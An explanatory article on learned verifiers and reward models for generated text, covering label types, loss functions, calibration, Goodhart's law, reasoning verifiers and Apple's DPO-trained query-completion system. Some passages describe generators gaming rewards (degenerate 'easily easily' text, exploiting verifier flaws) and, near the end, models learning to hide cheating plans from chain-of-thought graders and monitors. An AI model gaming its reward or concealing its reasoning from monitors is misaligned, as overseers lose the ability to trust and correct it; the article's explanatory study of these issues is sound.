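# Learned verifiers as reward signals for generated text: design, label needs and failure modes

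## What a learned verifier is and what it is used for

A learned verifier is a model that scores generated text for one stated property, after training on examples that people have judged. For example, when a user types "apps take me to the moo" into an app store's search box, a language model might suggest "moon landing VR" or "space exploration games". Not all suggestions are useful, and a large store generates far more than its staff could read. The store therefore pays people to judge a sample, trains a model to reproduce their judgements, and uses that model to score the rest. *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Apple and is the source of the example query.

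The *generator* is the language model that writes the text. It takes a prompt, which here is the typed prefix plus anything else the system supplies, such as a list of matching apps, and produces *candidates*. Each candidate is one output, which is a single completion in the simplest case and a whole list of suggestions in Apple's. The verifier takes a prompt x and a candidate y and returns a numerical score v(x, y), often between 0 and 1. The *property* is what the score is supposed to measure, such as relevance to the query or compliance with the store's safety policy. It should be narrow enough that two people who disagree about a case know what they are disagreeing about.

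A *gold label* is a human judgement that the builders trust enough to treat as the truth when they measure the verifier. *True quality* is how well the candidate has the property people care about. The two can differ because a hurried or badly instructed judge can give a wrong label. The verifier's score estimates the gold label, which is itself only an estimate of true quality.

### Neighbouring kinds of scorer

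A *rule-based check* is a program that tests a property exactly. For example, the app store can run each completion through its own search engine to see whether any results come back, or confirm that the output has the right format. Such a check needs no labels, but it is unreliable when the same meaning can be written in many ways. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which a rule can easily treat as different answers. Checking relevance almost always raises this problem, because nobody can list every completion that a user might welcome.

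A *reward model* is a learned scorer of overall preference. Its builders usually show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a score so that the chance of one answer beating the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt therefore leaves that chance unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, so a reward of 0.7 means little on its own. Scores from a safety verifier fitted to yes-or-no labels mean more on their own, and its owner can set one cut-off and apply it to every prompt.

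Another option is to skip training, give an off-the-shelf language model the policy, and ask it for a verdict. This requires labels only to check whether the verdicts are accurate. V and colleagues report that prompted judges often do worse than fine-tuned verifiers on reasoning benchmarks. It is unclear how far this finding applies to app-store relevance, since a general model may have learned a good deal about apps but nothing about a particular store's policy.

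In practice, the categories of verifier, reward model and language-model judge overlap. V and colleagues describe verifiers as serving as reward models, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classifies scorers of problems with known answers as one kind of reward model. A *generative verifier* is a language model that gives its verdict as text, often after written reasoning. It may start as a prompted judge and become a learned verifier once someone tunes it on human verdicts. Apple's system combines rules, trained verifiers and a language-model judge. Whatever a scorer is called, it helps to ask which human judgements went into it and what question the people making them were answering.

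### Origins

Preference rewards for text came before verifiers for maths answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward model to people's choices among four continuations of a passage, then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to score well on it. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the style of its fiction. Summaries went less well. With 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people, possibly because copying makes accuracy quick to check. The researchers had not wanted this, so the labels themselves were a poor measure of true quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their labellers. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter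 model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times the size. A year later, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to pick the solution most likely to be correct out of 100, though their labels came from matching the final answer and not from people reading each solution.

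### What people do with the score

Suppose the generator offers four completions for the moon query, and a relevance verifier scores them as follows: "moon landing VR" 0.84, "space exploration games" 0.77, "moon phase calendar" 0.31, "moo cow sounds" 0.12. (The numbers are invented.)

The simplest use is filtering. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system drops the last two suggestions and shows the others. A filter can also select training data for a generator, keeping only high-scoring examples. Filtering does not change the generator that produced the text, and if every suggestion scores below the cut-off, the user sees none.

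In *best-of-n* selection, the system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Here n is 4 and the user sees "moon landing VR". Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model works as well as a verifier even if its scores have no meaningful zero. Every request requires n generations, which is difficult for a search box that has to respond between keystrokes.

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier during training. The generator writes a candidate, the verifier scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring text more probable. These steps repeat many times. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled outputs and a verifier trained on at most 60,000 human labels, so the verifier scored more than 30 outputs for every human label. After training, the generator can work without the verifier.

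This training loop can produce nonsense. In one experiment, the same researchers rewarded a model for continuing passages of fiction in a way that a classifier of product reviews rated as positive. Without any constraint, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!", and its average score corresponded to 99.97% positive.

The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each candidate, the training program compares how probable the current generator makes it with how probable the starting model made it. It takes the logarithm of that ratio, multiplies it by a constant β, and subtracts the result from the score:

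R(x, y) = v(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π is the generator in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. A completion that is 100 times more probable under π than under π₀ receives a penalty of 4.6β. The average log ratio over the generator's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is called the KL penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the generator from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer and to keep its output close to the kind of text the scorer was trained on. In the fiction experiments, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

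β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the generator close to the starting model. In the generator that maximises the average penalised score, each candidate's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(v/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gave equal probability to the two best completions above, whose scores are 0.07 apart. With β at 0.1, the better one ends up about twice as probable as the other. With β at 0.01, it ends up about 1,100 times as probable, even though the difference in scores may be noise in the verifier. The penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so making an excellent answer 100 times more probable incurs the same penalty as doing so for gibberish.

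Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without the loop. Turn the reweighting formula round, and a candidate's score equals β times its log ratio plus a term that is the same for every candidate of that prompt. In a comparison of two candidates this term cancels. A training example therefore needs only a preferred candidate y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and training minimises

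−log σ( β · log[ π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ] − β · log[ π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the preferred text should gain probability, relative to the starting model, compared with the rejected text. Pairs that the generator has the wrong way round move it most, and pairs that it already separates widely hardly move it.

In the original method, people supply the preferences. Builders can instead sample several candidates per prompt, score them with a verifier, and pair a high-scoring candidate with a low-scoring one, as Apple's team did. The KL constraint still applies, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that it is implicit in the comparison with the starting model.

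DPO's training pairs record which candidate scored higher but not by how much, so a pair with verifier scores of 0.84 and 0.77 counts the same as one with 0.84 and 0.12, unless the builders discard near-ties. If the builders collect all the pairs before training, the verifier also never scores what the generator writes afterwards.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier that uses a cut-off score to accept or reject candidates can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is a bad candidate that it accepts, and a *false rejection* is a good candidate that it rejects. Here are invented counts for 1,000 completions with gold labels.

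| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **People judged it good** | 760 | 40 (false rejections) |
| **People judged it bad** | 30 (false acceptances) | 170 |

The verifier agrees with people on 930 of the 1,000 completions, or 93%, but it rejects 5% of the good ones and accepts 15% of the bad ones. Raising the cut-off would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. The right cut-off depends on the property being checked. If the store wrongly rejects a relevant completion, another usually takes its place, but a single harmful suggestion to a user who has typed something about depression is a serious failure.

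The share of accepted completions that are bad also depends on how often the generator writes bad ones. In the table, 30 of the 790 accepted completions are bad, just under 4%. If a worse generator's output is 80% bad, the same verifier, with the same two error rates, accepts 190 good completions and 120 bad ones, so 39% of the accepted completions are bad.

### Goodhart's law

So far we have assumed that the verifier's error rates stay fixed while the mix of good and bad outputs changes. Selecting outputs for their high scores changes the error rates too. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. It is often stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

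*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, uses Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Two matter most here. The milder one, regressional Goodhart, needs only an imperfect correlation between the score and true quality. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, both bell-shaped with the same spread. Candidates that score 3 units above average are then only 1.5 units above average in true quality, on average, and error accounts for the rest of their lead. The top scorer still has the highest expected quality, and anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

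Extremal Goodhart is worse, because selection pushes into a region where the verifier's score no longer tracks quality, often with little warning. Suppose that one completion in 1,000 is worthless but contains a phrase to which the verifier always gives its top score. On a test sample of typical completions, this flaw lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. But such a completion appears among the candidates in about 1% of requests with best-of-10 selection and 63% with best-of-1,000, and it is selected whenever it appears. Reinforcement learning can arrive at the same flaw without drawing 1,000 candidates at once, because each time it samples such a completion, the reward makes the next one more probable.

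El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur, and that long tails favour harm. The theorem concerns the limit of ever harder optimisation, so it does not give the point at which further optimisation against a particular verifier stops helping. Builders also cannot easily measure the tail, because a test set of a few thousand typical outputs contains hardly any extreme errors.

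## How human judgements are turned into a score

To train a verifier, its builders collect judgements, called labels, from human annotators. They then choose a loss function, which measures how badly the verifier's scores fit the labels, and adjust the verifier's weights until the loss is low. The right loss function depends on the question the annotators answered. That question also limits what the score can be used for.

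### Four kinds of label

The simplest label is a yes or no on one candidate. The annotator reads the typed prefix and one completion, say "moon phase calendar", and answers a question such as "Is this relevant to what the user typed?" A completion that barely passes gets the same yes as one that is exactly right. If the question is whether a completion follows a long safety policy, a "no" also doesn't show which clause it broke, which is one reason builders split policies into several yes/no statements.

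The usual loss for these labels is cross-entropy. If v is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, the loss is −log v for a completion labelled yes and −log(1 − v) for one labelled no. For a completion labelled no, a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.92 and a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalised much more. If 100 people judge the same completion and 70 say yes, the score with the lowest total loss is 0.7. Cross-entropy therefore pushes each score towards the share of people who would say yes, so builders can hope to read the score as a probability.

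A grade gives more detail. The annotator sees the same prefix and completion but picks a point on a scale, perhaps from 1 for useless to 5 for exactly what the user wants. The usual loss is the squared error (v − g)², where g is the grade and v is now a number on the same scale. The average grade minimises this loss, so a completion that half the annotators grade 1 and half grade 5 gets the same target as one that everybody grades 3. Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although annotators may not use the scale that way. Two annotators may also give different grades to completions they consider equally good.

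Asking annotators to pick the better of two completions for the same prefix avoids the need for a shared grading scale. A strict annotator and a lenient one can make the same choice even if they would have given different grades. But the label does not record how much better the chosen completion is, or whether both are bad.

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate a score s, which can be any number, and assumes that people prefer candidate A to candidate B with probability σ(s_A − s_B). Here σ is the same squeezing function as in the DPO formula. For a preferred candidate with score s₊ and a rejected one with score s₋, the loss is

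−log σ(s₊ − s₋)

DPO uses this loss too, with β times the log ratio in place of s.

Here is one update with invented numbers. An annotator prefers "space exploration games", which a half-trained verifier scores at 1.0, to "moon phase calendar", which it scores at 2.0. The verifier has the pair the wrong way round. It gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(−1.0) = 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as a score rises, is −0.73 for the preferred completion and +0.73 for the other. With a step size of 0.5, the update raises the first score by 0.37 and lowers the second by 0.37, giving 1.37 and 1.63. The probability of the annotator's choice rises to 0.43 and the loss falls to 0.84. A second step gives 1.65 and 1.35, which is the right order. (Real training changes the verifier's weights and not the scores directly, so the scores of similar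 completions move as well.)

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per candidate is enough to explain everyone's choices. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. The model also doesn't distinguish disagreement between annotators from candidates being close in quality. When 60% of annotators choose A over B, the best-fitting difference in scores is 0.41, whether everyone finds the two nearly equal or 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B.

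The last kind of label is a verdict on each step of a longer answer. The annotator sees a worked solution to a maths problem, split into lines, and marks each line right or wrong. The loss is cross-entropy again, summed over the lines. These labels show where a solution fails, but not whether a solution made of correct lines answers the question. The builder also has to choose how to combine the line scores. If four lines score 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, their product is 0.36 and their minimum is 0.40. The product tends to be lower for longer solutions, and twenty lines at 0.98 each give only 0.67.

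A three-word completion has no steps to judge, but each suggestion in a list is a natural unit that an annotator can mark separately. These labels don't capture repetition, because five suggestions can each be relevant and still all mean the same thing.

### Cut-offs and calibration

Because pairwise training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, the two scores in the worked example could just as well have started at 101 and 102. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection, but it can make a safety cut-off fail. Suppose a query is about self-harm and every candidate is unacceptable. Annotators can still say which one is least bad, and the verifier might score it 2.1, while a good completion of the moon query might score 1.4. Any cut-off low enough to accept the good completion also accepts the unacceptable one. The same weights score every prompt, so in practice scores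 may be roughly comparable across similar queries, but the loss does not guarantee this.

One fix is to collect yes/no labels for a sample of completions and fit a curve that converts the pairwise score s into a probability, p = σ(a·s + b), a method called Platt scaling. If the fit gives a = 1.5 and b = −2, a score of 2.8 corresponds to a 90% chance of being acceptable. However, the curve can only keep the ranking of completions or reverse it entirely, so it cannot correct the self-harm example, where the bad completion outscores the good one. For a property that needs a cut-off, it is safer to collect yes/no labels from the start.

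Even a verifier trained on yes/no labels needs to be checked for *calibration*, which means that its scores match the observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the completions it scores near 0.8 should be good. Builders can test this by grouping gold-labelled completions by score and counting the good ones in each group. If people judge only 128 of 200 completions scored near 0.8 to be good, the real rate is 64% and the verifier is overconfident in that range.

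The mix of training examples can cause such errors. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) always trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Balancing is sensible when one kind is rare, but it shifts the verifier's probabilities. Suppose half of a safety verifier's training examples are harmful, while only 1% of live completions are. If the verifier gives a completion a 0.9 chance of being harmful, the odds are 9 to 1, which may have been accurate in training. Among live completions the odds are 99 times smaller, about 1 to 11, so the true chance is roughly 8%. This assumes that the harmful training examples resemble the harmful completions the generator writes, and likewise for the harmless ones. If so, the builders can apply this correction without retraining. It doesn't change the rankings, so best-of-n selection is unaffected.

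When probabilities are calibrated, the cut-off can be calculated from how much harm each kind of error does. If showing a bad completion does 19 times as much harm as dropping a good one, the store should show a completion only when its chance of being good is above 19/20, or 95%. When the score is uncalibrated, a completion that scores 0.95 may not have a 95% chance of being good.

In reinforcement learning, the builders can use either the probability or the raw number that goes into σ as the reward. When the probability rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the raw number rises by 0.70. Once a candidate clearly passes, the probability can barely increase, but the raw number has no upper limit. Training on the raw number therefore keeps favouring higher scores for candidates that already pass, so any flaw in the verifier at very high scores matters more.

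### Three forms of model

The same labels can train different kinds of models. The smallest are usually *encoders*, which process a whole text at once and represent each word using the words on both sides of it, but do not write text. Builders add a small output layer that turns the encoder's representation into a score or a choice.

A second option is to start from a full language model and replace its word predictions with a single number. The model reads the prompt and candidate from left to right and produces a long list of internal values. A numeric output head multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results. With yes/no labels, σ turns the sum into a probability, and with pairwise labels, the sum is the Bradley-Terry score. Zhang and colleagues call verifiers of this form discriminative, and theirs takes the number from the model's output for one reserved vocabulary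 item.

A generative verifier keeps the word predictions. Its prompt contains the problem, the candidate, and a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next word:

v(x, y) = p("Yes" | x, y, question)

Training uses the ordinary language-model loss, which is −log p("Yes") for a correct solution and −log p("No") for an incorrect one. This is cross-entropy on the same labels as before. The score is the probability of "Yes" rather than the word itself, so it distinguishes a solution at 0.55 from one at 0.98.

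The verifier can also write out a check of the candidate before it answers. Two checks of the same candidate may reach different verdicts, so the builders can draw several and average them. With K written checks c₁ to c_K,

v(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ p("Yes" | x, y, c_k, question)

Zhang and colleagues average the probabilities from several checks and call this majority voting, although no votes are counted. Suppose five checks give probabilities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The averaged score is 0.40, whereas a single check would have given a score close to 1 or close to 0, depending on chance. The average mainly reflects how consistent the verifier is. If all five checks share a misunderstanding, they agree and are all wrong, so averaged scores still need calibration.

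The model needs examples of such checks to learn to write them, and a yes/no label does not contain one. Supplying these examples is the main extra work in training a reasoning verifier.

### What written reasoning adds

Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these forms on problems with known answers. Their main training set came from GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems that Cobbe and colleagues had used for the first maths verifiers. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems, and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem. An automatic answer checker labelled the solutions, so the experiment compares forms of model but doesn't test the quality of human judgement. The verifiers were Gemma models, Google's smaller open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

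Gemini 1.0 Pro also wrote the example checks. The researchers gave it a reference solution that reached the correct answer while it wrote, although the finished verifier worked without one. If they had instead asked it to grade each solution without a reference and kept the checks whose verdict was right, many poor checks would have survived, because a model that guesses is right half the time. They kept checks only for solutions where more than half of the checks agreed with the answer checker. This also removed some solutions where the answer checker was probably wrong, for instance because bad reasoning had happened to reach the right number.

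Most of the tests used best-of-n. Using the 9-billion-parameter reasoning verifier to pick among Gemini's solutions raised the share of GSM8K test problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised the score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%.

Those gains are measured against taking a single answer from the generator, and a large part of them comes from having any trained verifier at all. On the maths subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the researchers also reported the discriminative verifier's results:

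| MMLU subject | Single answer | Discriminative verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The reasoning verifier is ahead in every row, but only by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, and its lead is larger on the harder subjects. The comparison seems fair to the discriminative verifier, since the researchers tried more training settings for it than for their own method.

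A generative verifier that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as the discriminative verifier, or slightly better. Most of the reasoning verifier's advantage therefore comes from writing out a check before answering, and reading the score from the "Yes" or "No" adds little. In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, and a wrong solution doesn't account for the word "each". The discriminative verifier scored this solution at 0.999, and the reasoning verifier scored it at 0.0015.

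However, a written check can contain mistakes even when the verdict is right. In another example, a solution computes 90 / 7.5 as a percentage without converting 90 minutes to hours. The reasoning verifier correctly rejects it, but its check also marks the previous line as incorrect and then arrives at the same total as that line. Such a check could mislead a person trying to find out why a candidate failed.

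The quality of the example checks strongly affected how well the verifiers performed. Verifiers did better when the model that wrote the examples was given a reference solution, and better still with several checks per solution. On two simple tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining their last letters, a program could write perfect checks. On these tasks, a 2-billion-parameter reasoning verifier came close to an oracle with access to the right answers, even on lists longer than those in its training data. Across the two tasks, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3%.

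The researchers also added correct solutions to the verifier's training data, so that it learned to solve problems as well as judge them. This improved verification on every task, though adding too many solutions made it worse. A verifier derived from DPO, trained to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, did less well. Its score was the probability it assigned to a whole solution. Dividing that by the starting model's probability, as DPO theory prescribes, made the results worse.

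Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, performed worse than the smaller Gemma verifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained, although both wrote out their reasoning and used 32 votes. Gemini 1.0 Pro is now several generations old, so this result does not settle whether a small trained verifier would outperform a current model with a good prompt.

A verifier that reasons in writing takes a lot of compute each time it is used. On MATH, the reasoning verifier matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result with five candidates, 6.4 times fewer. But at 32 votes per candidate, it had to write 160 checks, while the discriminative verifier only had to output 32 scores. Fewer votes may be enough. Two votes already did better than a single check that takes the most probable word at each step, and on college mathematics one check per candidate beat the discriminative verifier.

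An app store would find it hard to fit even one written check between keystrokes. A reasoning verifier would be more practical offline, where it could score candidates for DPO pairs, but it is uncertain whether this would help. A verifier can check a maths solution line by line or apply a safety policy clause by clause, but there may be little to work out about whether "moon phase calendar" suits someone who wants to go to the moon.

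### Very small verifiers

The opposite approach is to make the verifier use as little compute as possible. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) points out that a large reward model needs no more compute after training ends, unless the system also uses it to score candidates for every request. She trained two encoders, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on public preference data.

She tried three ways of getting a judgement from the encoders. The first used the usual output layer on top of the encoder's representation. The second labelled every token (a word or part of a word) as coming from the preferred or the rejected answer. Neither worked well. Labelling tokens this way is much cruder than having people judge each step, since a rejected answer may contain only one bad sentence. The third method worked best. It put both answers in a single prompt that ended "The better option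 is choice", followed by a blank, and trained the encoder to fill the blank with 0 or 1. As in a generative verifier, the verdict is a predicted word.

Pan tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Her "specialists" are separate models for chat, reasoning and safety.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
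| Three large specialists | 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| One model for all three areas | 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Three small specialists | 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |

The 400-million-parameter reasoning specialist slightly outscored a reward model 175 times its size. On chat it was 11 points behind, and training on ordinary conversations first closed about half of that gap. Specialisation helped a good deal, since even the small specialists beat the large all-purpose model in two of the three areas, which suits a builder who wants one verifier per property. However, "safety" here means judging whether a model should have refused a request, which differs from applying an app store's policy.

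Pan acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. Her models take both answers together as input, while the official RewardBench evaluation does not show them side by side. A model that can only compare two answers cannot score a single completion against a cut-off. To pick the best of 16 candidates, it needs 15 comparisons in a knockout or 120 to compare every pair, while a model that scores candidates one at a time needs 16 runs. Its choices may also be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

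High accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't show that a verifier is useful as a reward. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) tests this more directly. It introduces PrefBERT, a small fine-tuned language model that scores long answers, and uses those scores as the reward in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each candidate's score with those of other candidates for the same prompt. The researchers trained other generators on ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference answer, on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words with those in a reference, and on a general preference reward model. The generator trained with PrefBERT wrote better answers overall than the others and came close to larger models of the same family. So a small verifier can supply a useful training signal, at least for long answers, though suggestions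 of three or four words give it much less text to score.

### Choosing the verifier's input

The builders also decide what input the verifier gets besides the candidate. To judge relevance, it needs the user's prompt. A safety verifier can more easily do without the prompt, which lets the system score each completion once and reuse the result for every user. But some completions are harmful only in context. For example, "fasting tracker" is an ordinary suggestion for most people but a bad one for somebody who has typed "eating disorder help".

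The verifier should generally get the information that the annotators used, including retrieved context such as the list of matching apps. Whether "space exploration games" is a useful suggestion depends on whether the store has any. If the annotators saw the list and the verifier does not, the same input can be labelled yes on one day and no on another because the store's catalogue has changed. Cross-entropy then pushes the score towards the average of the two labels, and collecting more labels will not help.

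A reference answer makes judging easier, but a live search box has none because the user has not finished typing. For past searches, a builder could use the query that the user went on to type, though a good suggestion may look nothing like it. Zhang and colleagues used references only to produce the example checks, not as input to the verifier, so that it would not depend on information it would lack in use.

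The generator's reasoning is the most contested input to a grader. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a grader that reads it could catch mistakes that the answer hides. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, to keep models from evading the separate monitoring of that reasoning.

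If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions a plan to cheat, the generator can gain the same reward by not cheating or by not mentioning the plan. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward reduces the pressure on the generator to disguise it.

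OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and its reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

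A grader that is given only the final answer will accept a correct answer that the generator reached through faulty reasoning. Maths verifiers avoid this by taking the worked solution as input. To do the same while withholding the chain of thought, a builder can ask the generator to include its working in the answer and give the verifier only that answer.

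## How several scores are combined into one reward

An app store's suggestions should be relevant, safe and likely to lead to a download, and its builders can score each property separately. DPO and reinforcement learning, however, need a single number for each candidate. The builders therefore have to choose a formula to combine the scores, and that formula determines which candidate wins when the scores rank the candidates differently.

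### Apple's query-completion system

Older query completion systems look up past queries and rank the matches, which helps little when a prefix is new. Yuan and colleagues' system at Apple also looks up past queries, but it searches the store for apps that match the prefix as well. It puts both the queries and the apps into the generator's prompt. The prompt also includes the apps' titles, descriptions and ratings, and how often each past query led to an action such as a download. The generator then writes a list of up to ten suggestions at once.

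The generator first learned to imitate a larger language model, the teacher. The teacher wrote lists, another model criticised them, and the teacher revised them until further changes were minor. The team added human-labelled lists, which made up about a tenth of the training set, and fine-tuned the teacher on the mixture. The teacher then wrote about 50,000 examples for the generator to learn from. For the next stage, DPO, the team scored each list on seven properties.

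| Property | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A verifier fine-tuned on human judgements |
| Safety | A verifier trained on human labels that follow the store's policy |
| Grounding in context | A language-model judge that votes on whether a suggestion follows from the apps and past queries in the prompt |
| Grounding in the catalogue | A rule that runs the suggestion through the store's search engine and checks that reasonable results come back |
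| Engagement | Past conversion rates, both for this prefix and overall |
| Diversity | A formula that measures how much the suggestions' search results overlap |
| Format | A rule that checks for an opening tag, one query per line and a closing tag |

The context judge also depends partly on human labels, because the team trained it on data from the teacher and on examples that people had validated.

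Several of these checks apply to one suggestion at a time, so the system has to combine as many as ten scores into one for the list. For relevance, suggestions near the top count more. With the usual logarithmic discount, the first three positions have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Three suggestions that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 then have a weighted average of 0.71, while the same suggestions in reverse order average 0.54. Safety scores are not averaged this way, because a single unsafe suggestion makes the whole list unsafe.

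The diversity formula measures how evenly the search results spread over different apps, then subtracts a penalty for apps that appear under more than one suggestion. If two suggestions return two apps each and all four are different, the list scores 0.96 out of 1. If both return the same two apps, the list scores 0. The formula therefore penalizes pairs such as "workout apps for women" and "women workout apps", which differ in wording but return much the same results.

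The reward for a list is

R = F · (w₁·relevance + w₂·engagement + w₃·safety + w₄·catalogue + w₅·context + w₆·diversity)

where F is 1 if the format is right and 0 if it is wrong. F is a *gate*, meaning a condition that sets the whole reward to zero when it fails. A list that the store's software cannot read earns nothing, however good its suggestions are. The other six properties, including safety, are terms in a weighted sum. Apple's team tuned the weights to its business needs and did not publish them.

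For DPO, the team kept only pairs of lists whose rewards differed by at least a set margin, typically 0.08 to 0.10, and then took those with the largest gaps, typically four per prefix. Suppose five lists score 0.81, 0.78, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.41. Eight of the ten possible pairs pass a margin of 0.10, and the worst list is the rejected one in three of the four pairs with the largest gaps. Choosing pairs this way probably trains the generator more to avoid bad lists than to distinguish good lists from excellent ones.

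### What the Apple results show

The team tested its models on 50,000 prefixes from real traffic and gave more weight to prefixes that people type often. Here are the results for the larger of its two generators, with the older ranking system for comparison.

| System | Prefixes with suggestions | Relevance | Unsafe | Not in catalogue | Not in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older ranking system | 84.6% | 0.646 | 0.37% | 0.28% | – |
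| Imitation only | 93.8% | 0.685 | 1.01% | 3.96% | 9.72% |
| DPO without engagement | 93.1% | 0.690 | 0.64% | 0.56% | 10.54% |
| DPO with all rewards | 93.0% | 0.687 | 0.65% | 0.49% | 9.43% |

(The last three columns give the share of prefixes for which at least one suggestion failed the check.)

DPO without the engagement reward cut the unsafe rate from 1.01% to 0.64% and removed most of the suggestions that led to empty search pages. But the diversity score fell from 75.8 to 74.1, and suggestions that strayed from the context became slightly more common, even though the reward included a term for context. A weighted sum allows this because the total can rise while one of its terms falls.

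The older system had lower unsafe and empty-search rates than the full model, although the paper describes the full model as superior on all metrics. Part of the older system's advantage comes from offering no suggestions for 15% of traffic, since a prefix without suggestions cannot count as unsafe. Among prefixes that did get suggestions, its unsafe rate still works out lower, at about 0.44% compared with 0.70% for the full model.

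These offline figures come from the same checks that supplied the reward, so the measured unsafe rate would also fall if the generator had learned to write unsafe suggestions that the safety verifier misses. The paper gives neither the verifiers' accuracy nor the number of labels used to build them, and says only that the approach needs "modest human labels". Accuracy matters more when the rates are this low. If the safety verifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless lists, most of the 0.64% would be false alarms.

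Human ratings provide some independent evidence about the relevance verifier. Raters scored individual suggestions, and the averages were 0.653 for the older system, 0.689 for the imitation-only model and 0.698 for the model trained with DPO but no engagement reward. These are close to the verifier's own scores, so it seems to have stayed roughly in line with human judgement even after the team trained against it. The match is not exact because raters saw the deployed system, in which the large generator writes lists in advance for common prefixes and a smaller, faster one handles the rest. The paper reports no human check of safety.

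Adding the engagement reward had mixed effects. The large generator's engagement result against the older system rose from −1.32% to +6.58%. (The paper defines this measure as the share of prefixes on which a model wins, which cannot be negative, so the figures are presumably wins minus losses.) Raters also compared whole lists side by side, scoring a slight preference as 1 and a strong one as 2. Their average preference over the older system fell from +0.69 to +0.40, below the +0.5 for imitation alone. Ratings of individual suggestions hardly changed, so raters seem to have disliked something about the lists as a whole, but the paper gives no margins of error for these ratings.

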